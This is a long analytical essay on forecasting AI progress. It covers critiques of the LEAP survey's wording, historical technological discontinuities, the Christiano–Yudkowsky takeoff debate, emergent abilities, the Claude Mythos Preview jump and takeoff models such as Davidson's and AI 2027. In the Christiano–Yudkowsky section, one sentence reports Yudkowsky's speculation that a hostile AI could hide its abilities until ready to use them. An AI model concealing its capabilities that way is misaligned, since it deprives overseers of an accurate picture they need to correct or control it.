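Bundling is not always a mistake, since abilities that all depend on the same missing skill could arrive together. But a forecaster needs to give a reason to expect this, because a survey can describe abilities in the same paragraph even if they don't depend on the same skill.

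### Was LEAP's slow scenario too fast?

LEAP asked people "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress". On average, experts answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. Superforecasters averaged 14% for the rapid scenario, and the public averaged 26%. This was one of the few questions on which the public expected faster progress than the experts.

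The institute published these results on November 10, 2025. Within days, Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the slow scenario was "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" and that respondents could not choose anything slower. Bouchard, who doubts that AGI is near, worried about anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward whatever a question mentions. If the slowest option already includes household robots and AI that can do half of all day-long programming jobs, respondents may take those things for granted.

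Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that respondents had to pick the *best match*, so a world in which AI stagnated would still count as slow. Murphy also said that every extra scenario makes a survey longer and the answers less careful, and that other LEAP questions left room for much lower expectations. Some panelists thought the slow scenario was barely an improvement on existing AI, or that AI had already reached it.

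Bouchard describes the slow scenario as nearly AGI, which is hard to accept if AGI means matching humans at nearly all cognitive work. The AI in that scenario rarely solves a difficult problem, fails at half of the day-long programming jobs, and matches a competent assistant only on well-defined tasks that take up to an hour. Bouchard's objection is stronger for robots. Bouchard points out that the forecasting site Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general-purpose household robot until mid-2032, although its definition includes conditions that LEAP's doesn't. So the lowest level included at least one ability that nobody could take for granted by 2030.

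Events since then have favored a high starting point. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Bouchard, by contrast, had put the chance of AI reaching even the slow scenario by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%. That estimate now looks far too low for the scenario's cognitive abilities, whatever happens with robots.

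None of this settles whether the wording influenced the answers. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that it probably had little influence, since people gave the slow scenario only 28% and so didn't seem to see it as a high bar. Bouchard answered that asking only one version of a question can't show whether its wording biased the answers, just as a drug trial with no control group can't show how well the drug works. That seems right. Small changes in wording have changed AI forecasts a lot before, as with the 69-year gap between the dates for automating all tasks and all occupations. In an earlier survey by the same institute, people put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages, and at 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events. Murphy thinks very small probabilities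 are a special case, but agrees that framing matters and says LEAP is testing for it.

### A share of votes is not a probability

Bouchard also objected to how the institute summarized the answers. The report and the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), originally presented them as the chance of each scenario, with the average expert giving rapid progress a "23% chance." But the survey had asked for a share of panelists. Bouchard compares this to an election forecast. If a model predicts that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote, his chance of winning the election might be 80% or 90%, not 55%.

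The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences. Three different questions are easy to confuse:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

LEAP asked the last question, but a footnote in the report described the middle one, and the main text presented the results as if they answered the first.

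Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she expects is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

which is her best answer if the institute scores forecasts by their squared error, as it does. If it scored them by the plain size of the error, her best answer would be 20%, because that is the share she expects in the more likely case. So the same belief can produce an answer of 36% or 20%. Under the institute's scoring, the answer is sure to equal the probability only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and right.

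Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking panelists to predict how the panel would vote. He argued that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", because people may still disagree in 2030 about what happened, whereas the institute can count votes. He also argued that the question separates a panelist's own opinion from the group's, so a panelist who will call progress rapid no matter what can still make a useful forecast of what the others will say. He thought the error had little effect on the report, because each of its five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

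titotal accepted that some questions need to be scorable, and that the rest of the report might be fine. But one number can't distinguish someone who thinks rapid progress has an even chance from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. Only about four of the report's 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, and this was the closest to what most readers wanted to know.

By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the wording. The report now gives 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The summary now matches the question, but we still don't know which question people thought they were answering. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it, and the institute's own researchers had also mixed up the versions. The numbers are still some evidence that the panel expected something between the extremes, but they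 don't support using 23% as the experts' probability of rapid progress.

### The 2026 forecasts of AGI

The institute asked directly about AGI in spring 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. This standard is more demanding than matching an ordinary professional.

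This time panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. This wording avoids confusing shares with probabilities, although the answer still depends partly on what people think of the panel. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

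The dates are easy to misread because they leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. An expert who gave all the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (80% of 50%), reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. But the institute's heading describes the median forecast as AGI "by 2050". In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, similarly complained that another LEAP summary left out the nuance of the full report.

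The institute's summary gives no AGI date for the public and omits all three groups' answers about when the rapid scenario would arrive. It does compare their forecasts for a narrower ability, completing software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80% of these by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. In 2025 the public had put slightly more weight on rapid progress than the experts had, but its median forecast for this one ability was seven years later than theirs.

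The survey also asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that it would match agriculture or the Industrial Revolution and an 11% chance that it would be even larger, on the scale of the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% chance of transformative change, compared with 32% in the 2025 survey. Superforecasters gave about the same estimates, and the public was more conservative.

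The median answers, however, put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only 20%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is an average and the other combines medians. But they suggest that many experts think AI could match the Industrial Revolution without reaching AGI as the survey defines it. If so, these experts don't think AGI is necessary for change on that scale, though they may think it would be sufficient.

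### Are coarse levels good enough for planning?

Planners may not need to know the exact path of AI progress. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. For the same two scenarios, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives an American life expectancy in 2100 of 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. A pension fund can check whether it would stay solvent in both cases, and adding a scenario halfway between them would make little difference to that check.

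Özcan and colleagues likewise wrote their scenarios to inform decisions, not to predict a single outcome. A policy that works in both "The Plateau" and "Big AI" probably also works in many of the situations between them, but an intermediate situation can have problems of its own. For instance, AI might be good enough to replace junior staff but not good enough to make up for the shortage of experts that follows.

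A large gap between levels can also be accurate if progress is fast. One LEAP panelist cited METR's time horizons as growing four- to tenfold a year. In programming, going from 8-hour jobs to 5-day jobs (about 40 working hours) is a fivefold increase, which would take 8 to 14 months at those rates. The full step from slow to moderate would probably take longer, because the AI also has to go from doing half of the jobs to doing almost all of them. But even two or three years is a short time for a change that looks so large in the scenario descriptions.

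Something similar happened while the 2026 survey was still open. When it began on April 20, the longest software tasks that any tested AI could do with 80% success took a skilled person an hour and a half. The three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, enough to meet the public's forecast.

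A big difference between two levels doesn't make the step between them discontinuous. If programming ability had been growing fivefold every year, another fivefold increase over the next year would continue the trend, however different the two levels sound. The same increase overnight would be a discontinuity of one year. A list of levels without dates doesn't show which case applies.

### How to fix a list of levels

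The simplest improvement is to score each ability separately. A survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* asked for forecasts on individual benchmarks, which anyone can later check against the results. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But Epoch AI points out that two people could agree about the scores and still disagree about AGI, if one thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Forecasters therefore need to be asked a general question as well.

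As titotal suggests, that general question could ask for the probability of each scenario, and then for a forecast of how the panel will vote. The probabilities would show what people believe, and the institute could score the forecasts. Surveys could also measure the effect of wording by giving different versions to different groups. If the answers differ, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining them, as with the questions about automating tasks and occupations. This is better than choosing whichever date one prefers, but the average of two dates 69 years apart may not describe what anyone believes.

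LEAP could also add levels, most usefully one at the bottom in which AI in 2030 is little better than it was in 2025. Bouchard asked for this, and it would show how many panelists had chosen "slow" only because nothing slower was available. Another useful level, with projects of a month or six months, would fit between moderate and rapid, where programming jumps from five-day jobs to AI that no freelancer can beat. Panelists already spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so the institute can't add many levels to every ability. Separating robots from everything else would probably help the most for the least effort, since panelists most expected robots to advance at a different pace from the other abilities.

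Adding more levels still wouldn't show how quickly AI moves between them. Suppose one forecaster expects the moderate level in 2027 and the rapid level in 2040, while another expects them in 2030 and 2031. Both would forecast the moderate level for the end of 2030, but the first expects society to have 13 years to adjust and the second expects one. Asking forecasters for both dates would reveal this difference. The scenario *AI 2027* does something similar by dating successive milestones in automated research.

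In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely a rapid acceleration of AI progress would be after each of several hypothetical results from tests of AI systems. With only 18 people, the answers are a rough guide to what forecasters think, but a larger survey could show which test results, if any, they would treat as a sign that a threshold was close.

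## How often does technology jump ahead of its trend?

The history of other technologies gives a starting estimate of how likely AI is to jump ahead of its trend. The fewer technologies that have leapt decades ahead of their trends, the stronger the reason we would need to expect a leap around AGI.

The research group AI Impacts spent years looking for cases where technology jumped ahead of its trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from building height to particle accelerator energy.

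### Measuring a jump in years

Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention now takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so AI Impacts counts a discontinuity of 95 years.

AI Impacts calls a jump "moderate" if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and "large" if it is bigger. A jump is "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly doesn't fit it, which is a matter of judgment. AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced all 14, since one event can break several trends. Twelve of the 38 trends studied, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump.

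Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT rose from roughly 0.5 to 2, or two doublings. In 1945 it rose to about 4,500, another eleven doublings. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak.

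The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner and 351 years ahead of the trend in how fast a military load could cross. As Katja Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history*, the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, which was only six years ahead of the trend for ships, but it couldn't fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross. Planes didn't count on this measure until they had the range, so sixteen years of steady gains in speed showed up as a single jump.

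In 1957, intercontinental missiles jumped about 500 years ahead of the trend. Grace thinks a close observer could have predicted this, because rockets were gaining speed faster than planes and any rocket fast enough to cross an ocean would be far faster than a plane.

### Which trends, and which measures?

The 32% figure is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a less selective sample, 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Sempere judged that 12 of them (24%) had made a big jump at some point, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps, which gives 8%. The guess may be slightly low. Of the technologies Sempere rated as plausible big jumps, AI Impacts had already investigated seven and confirmed three, and using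 that rate instead of a third would give about 10%.

These figures are the chances of a jump at any time in a technology's history. AI Impacts puts the chance for a single trend in a single year at about 0.1%. A pivotal-threshold argument that relies on a jump requires it to happen when AI reaches human level, so the yearly figure is a better starting point than the 32%.

The result also depends on what one measures. AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that came closest to tracking how well a product did its main job. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, 227 years ahead of the trend for altitude, but it couldn't reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Six trends are a small sample, but they are a reason to be more impressed by a jump in what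 AI can do for people than by a jump on one benchmark.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that allows for this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. AI progress may be accelerating as well, in which case extending a straight line through past progress would make the acceleration look like jumps.

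Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look big in slow fields and small in fast ones. Explosives had been doubling in power about every 500 years, so a 1.4% improvement counted as ten years of progress. If an index of AI capability doubles every year, a ten-year jump requires a roughly thousandfold gain. A tenfold gain overnight would astonish researchers, but it would count as only 3.3 years and wouldn't make AI Impacts' list. It is therefore not very reassuring that the study found no ten-year jumps in its two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around 2012.

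Jumps also tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the record temperature for superconductors by 140 years' worth of progress, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, the main reason to worry about a jump in AI may be the faster progress that follows it.

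### Is AGI an exception?

Jumps could be rare for technology in general and still likely for AGI, if AGI differs from other technologies in a way that makes a jump more likely. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven reasons to expect a jump with AGI. The group found none of them convincing, though it considers the question open.

One argument for expecting a jump in AI compares humans with chimpanzees. The two are closely related, but only humans build power stations, so perhaps a small change to an AI could also make an enormous difference. AI Impacts answers that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not engineering, and by that standard humans may not be so far ahead of other apes. Much of our advantage may also come from language and shared knowledge rather than from better individual brains. AI Impacts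 rates the argument as weak for now but thinks further research could make it compelling.

Another argument for a jump is that intelligence may depend on one undiscovered simple idea, and that everything will work once somebody finds it. AI Impacts finds this weak too, because people have invented plenty of simple and valuable things without causing jumps. We would need some reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple.

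AI Impacts thinks unused computing power can make a jump bigger but can't create one, which seems right. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains the first AGI could immediately run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts thinks that expecting a jump from this is mostly a confusion, because any software is easy to copy, and a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that ran on the same machines. This describes the present well, since AI companies already fill their data centers with models slightly weaker than the next ones.

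AI Impacts also doubts that self-improvement would cause a discontinuity, because feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate the world. It said it would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models pointed to very fast growth. Some models now do, although nobody knows whether the returns to research are high enough to produce it. Of AI Impacts' assessments, this one has held up worst. Even so, self-improvement would produce an acceleration, which is not strictly a discontinuity.

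I think the best case for an exception is what AI Impacts calls "uneven skills". To replace a person completely, a machine has to be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will be far better than a person at some parts. AI Impacts replies that people usually start using machines for those parts earlier, as drivers did with computer navigation. But it admits that this doesn't work for everything, because nobody can give a human driver a computer's speed.

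AI Impacts considered this argument successfully countered unless it had missed similar jumps elsewhere, but it had not yet finished its historical study and had verified only about five discontinuities of any kind. The finished study includes transatlantic flight, where a plane's speed was useless until it had the range to cross, and the intercontinental missile. Grace also concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. The argument therefore deserves more weight than AI Impacts gave it. It fits AI quite well, since AI already works much faster than people but often can't finish a job without them.

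### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano's case for gradual change is that if someone can build a powerful system, someone could probably have built a slightly worse but still very useful one earlier. Competition makes this more likely. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more valuable once its bullets pass a certain speed. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the gun's performance might jump while its value for money hardly changed. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern.

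Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the two men's debate in late 2021, reports Christiano's prediction that the world economy will complete a doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% now. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

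Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that the slightly worse versions will matter much. A plane that can't quite take off is useless, and so is a bomb that can't quite sustain a chain reaction. Even if some underlying quantity rises smoothly, the results may be sudden. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI's IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. (Tripling an IQ score isn't meaningful, but the example doesn't depend on that.) Yudkowsky also thinks there might be no economic warning, because regulators could keep useful products off the market for years and a hostile AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to use them.

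They also disagree about self-improvement. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky accepts the order but thinks the gap could be a month or even an hour. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average and grows if each produces 1.001.

The comparison leaves out how long a generation lasts. At 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations. In a bomb, where a generation lasts about ten billionths of a second, that would take a few microseconds. If each generation of AI took three months, doubling would take 173 years. So barely crossing the threshold would change very little, as in the equations for automated research.

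Both men expect steady growth for most of the way, so their views are hard to test. They did make one bet, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely than Christiano did. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard. That slightly favors Yudkowsky's view, but Google DeepMind had come one point short a year earlier, and Christiano expects slightly worse versions like that to come first.

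Christiano's view of self-improvement has held up better so far. OpenAI's Codex was already helping programmers in 2021, and five years later AI seems to have roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, by METR's estimate. So the stage of mediocre self-improvement has lasted for years. AI doesn't yet do the research alone, and the shift to that could still be abrupt.

The economy looks more like Yudkowsky's picture. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, as Christiano thought they might, but world output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double it in four years. This doesn't refute him, because output hasn't doubled in a single year either. But if AI soon becomes able to do all AI research, as some forecasters expect, there may not be time for a four-year doubling first. Much of the warning he hoped for may then never appear in the economic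 figures, and people would have to look for it in the capabilities of AI systems.

### What happened to "emergent abilities"?

How much warning we get of new capabilities depends on whether capabilities improve smoothly. During the 2021 debate, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody had been able to tell from the trend which score would make a model useful. Useful abilities had appeared without any sign of them in the perplexity figures.

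*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks, including some kinds of arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It called these abilities "emergent". *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) found that most of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

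Suppose a task succeeds only if every step is right, and each step is equally likely to be right.

| Success at each step | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A small rise in the reliability of each step, from 95% to 99.9%, takes the 100-step task from almost certain failure to likely success. It would be odd to call that a mirage if people care about the task, since a program that is 95% correct may not run at all. But the change isn't sudden by AI Impacts' standard. The error rate has to fall fiftyfold, which would take more than five years if it halved every year. People can also correct occasional mistakes, so an AI may become useful well before it can finish the task alone.

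Scoring doesn't explain every jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss, the error they make in predicting text. On some tasks, even with partial credit, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then they improved. So ability can jump while loss falls smoothly, either because a task needs many steps to go right or because a model can't begin to do the task until it predicts text well enough.

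Someone who knows where the threshold is can predict either kind of jump, but people usually find out where it is by crossing it. The post *takes on takeoff* adds a harder case, in which a technique that fails in small models starts to work in large ones. Many research groups might then discover it at about the same time, but beforehand it would look like any other idea that doesn't work.

### Claude Mythos Preview

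Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, appeared to jump ahead of the trend. Anthropic tracks its models with an index, adapted from one by Epoch AI, that combines hundreds of benchmarks into one score. The scores had been rising in nearly a straight line. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored about 153 and that Mythos Preview, two months later, scored about 161. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months. The title's "eight months" comes from Anthropic's highest estimate of the speedup, a factor of 4.28, which makes two months equal to 8.6 months of progress at the earlier rate.

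AI Impacts' scale subtracts the two months that passed. Anthropic later gave a more direct figure, quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend line that rose by 13.6 points a year, or about five months early. Epoch AI built a separate index for hacking skills alone in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and estimated that the model was seven months early, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

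| Basis | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| Scores read off the graph | 4 |
| Steepest change of pace | 7 |
| Distance above Anthropic's trend line | 5 |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | 7 |

So this jump was about half a year, while a moderate jump on AI Impacts' scale starts at ten years. Mythos Preview would have had to gain about 136 points at once to jump ten years. The jump also might not count as robust. Anthropic says the error bars are large because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure such a capable model, and its estimate of the change in pace could be as low as 1.86.

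Half a year is a lot in a field this fast, though. Forecasting AI Futures converts the gain into a time horizon at 50% success and estimates a rise from 12 hours to 87. That estimate is probably too high, since Mythos Preview only about doubled METR's previous record at 80% success.

Another question is whether a lasting change of pace followed Mythos Preview, as it often did in AI Impacts' cases. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later, was back within the error bars of the old trend, but it was a less capable model and Mythos Preview had little time to help build it. Better evidence comes from the successor, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes its AI research ability as on the expected trendline and its hacking skills as only modestly better than Mythos Preview's. Anthropic also traced the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human researchers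 working without much help from AI. These facts mostly support the view of Forecasting AI Futures that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, though other data from 2026 may not.

The effects of Mythos Preview were more abrupt than its place on the index suggests. On a test of reproducing known software flaws, it scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. But when Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview could do this reliably. An attack needs many steps to go right, so we would expect a gap like this from the table of 20-step and 100-step tasks.

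Epoch AI then studied 21 organizations that used Mythos Preview to secure their software. They reported 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. Better AI may not account for all of this increase, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use, and earlier models could perhaps have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned. But Anthropic offered the free use because the new model alarmed it. A half-year jump in capability was enough to change what people did, and their response contributed to the sudden effect.

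## How do forecasters model a jump or an acceleration?

When a model such as Mythos Preview is ahead of the trend, this may reflect a one-off jump or the start of faster progress. These two possibilities lead to very different forecast dates, and it can take a year or more to find out which is correct.

Take an AI whose time horizon is 16 hours, or two working days. A horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, is 125 times as long, which is just under seven doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, it gets there in about 28 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, it takes about 21 months. If the doublings stay at four months but a new model gains three of them overnight at the start, it takes 16. (That jump is a discontinuity of one year.)

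| Time horizon in hours | Steady doublings | Shrinking doublings | One-off jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 45 | 47 | 362 |
| After 12 months | 128 | 167 | 1,024 |
| After 24 months | 1,024 | 6,600 | 8,192 |
| After 36 months | 8,192 | 61 million | 65,536 |

After a year, the accelerating path is less than 0.4 of a doubling ahead of the steady one, which is easy to miss in the measurements. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI's time horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. That is 4.3 doublings, so the choice of test tasks matters about eleven times as much as a year of this acceleration. The gap between the two paths reaches a full doubling only in month 17, and by month 21 the accelerating AI is doing year-long projects.

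A jump is easy to see, but it is also easy to mistake for a faster growth rate. Someone who drew a line from the start of the path with the jump to month 12 would conclude that the horizon doubles every two months, and would overestimate the horizon at the three-year mark by a factor of 64.

### Extending a trend whose doublings get shorter

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on November 13, 2026 (Li, Gao and colleagues, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, 2026). Population growth began to slow within about a decade of the forecast, and the date has now passed.

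The method calculates a date from the current level, the current doubling time, how much shorter each doubling is than the last, and the level that counts as the goal. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/0.1 = 40 months. With 5% shrinkage they fit into 80 months, and with 20% into 20. Over that same range, from 5% to 20%, the date for 2,000 hours moves only from 24 months to 16. So a small error in the shrinkage has a limited effect on a forecast of the next few doublings but makes a forecast of the blow-up unreliable.

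The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives two reasons to expect each doubling of AI's time horizon to take less time than the last. AI may speed up AI research, and AI should eventually beat people at tasks of every length, at which point its time horizon is infinite. The second reason depends partly on how the time horizon is defined. An infinite time horizon means only that no task is too long for the AI to do as well as a person, and an AI could reach that point while its abilities improved at an ordinary pace.

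The forecast date depends heavily on the choice of curve. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, found that his forecast for the full automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034, when he assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes the same time rather than less time than the last. With constant doublings at the faster pace of recent years, about four months each, the date was 2030. Kokotajlo also doesn't know whether an AI that can replace a company's programmers needs a horizon of a month or a hundred years, a difference of almost three and a half years at four months per doubling.

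Growth can keep accelerating without leading to a singularity, where a quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord imagines seeing growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If growth kept rising by ten points a month, the quantity would be 310 times its starting level after a year, but it would never become infinite. A forecaster who assumes that each doubling takes a constant percentage less time than the last is assuming a singularity, not inferring one from the data, because the first few months fit either curve.

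### Davidson's simulation of computing power

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to explain the acceleration instead of extrapolating it. His *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) is built around "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a lab uses ten times as much computing power and its software becomes five times as efficient, effective compute rises fiftyfold.

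The two most important inputs are the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every task, and how much less is needed for one that can do 20% of them. Davidson based the first on estimates of the human brain. The simulation divides AI research, on both software and chips, into many tasks, each of which becomes automatable when effective compute reaches a certain level. Automating tasks adds to research effort, and the simulation uses a version of Jones's equation to calculate how much that effort improves software. Better software raises effective compute, which makes more tasks automatable.

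Suppose 100% automation requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Going from 20% to 100% then takes four years. If automation raises growth to a hundredfold a year after the first two years, it takes three.

Davidson's median forecast was that AI would take roughly three years to go from being able to do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it. The 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.8 and 12.5 years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after AI could do all human work. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the forecast to the face of Mount Everest because the change would be continuous but very steep.

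The simulation can't produce a true jump, because the tasks are spread out across the gap. It can represent many tasks that depend on one missing skill only if the gap is very narrow. The width of the gap is the main weakness because it largely determines the length of the takeoff, and in 2023 nobody had seen an AI at either end of the gap.

Newer data have mostly changed the starting date. Davidson's original settings gave AGI in 2040, but spending on computing power and progress in software both exceeded his assumptions. The AI Futures Project reports that the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated figures. Epoch AI's GATE model, which follows the same approach, gives 2034 with its median settings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also places the central estimates of compute-based models in the 2030s.

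Other work models the acceleration differently. GATE and Davidson's simulation both continue past full automation of AI research, but neither was designed to model that period well, so the final year before superhuman AI was their least reliable part. Davidson later studied that period separately with Forethought, holding hardware fixed, and then added feedback from the rest of the economy. The AI Futures Project still uses effective compute, but estimates how much is needed from the performance of actual AI systems rather than from a comparison with the brain.

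### The milestones behind AI 2027

The best-known forecast of an acceleration is a story, *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI going from automated coding to superintelligence within a single year. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

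A forecast published with the story broke the takeoff into milestones and assigned each one a speed-up, meaning how many times faster AI research would go than with people alone. The group has since replaced its superhuman coder milestone with a slightly weaker "Automated Coder" and added one for general ability.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up assumed for *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, now Automated Coder | Replace all of an AI company's programmers | 5 |
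| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace all of its human researchers | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | 250 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Not in the original list |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice the gap between the best and the median professional, at virtually everything cognitive | 2,000 |

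For each step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then shortened that time to account for AI speeding up the research. If people would need ten years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, and the speed-up rises smoothly from 5 times to 25 times, the step takes about a year. The forecasters chose the speed-ups using their own judgment, so the acceleration was largely an assumption they put into the model.

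In December 2025 the AI Futures Model replaced this approach. It calculates the speed-ups instead, in three stages. AI first automates coding, which lets a lab run its experiments sooner. It then improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it at least matches the best human researcher. After that, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

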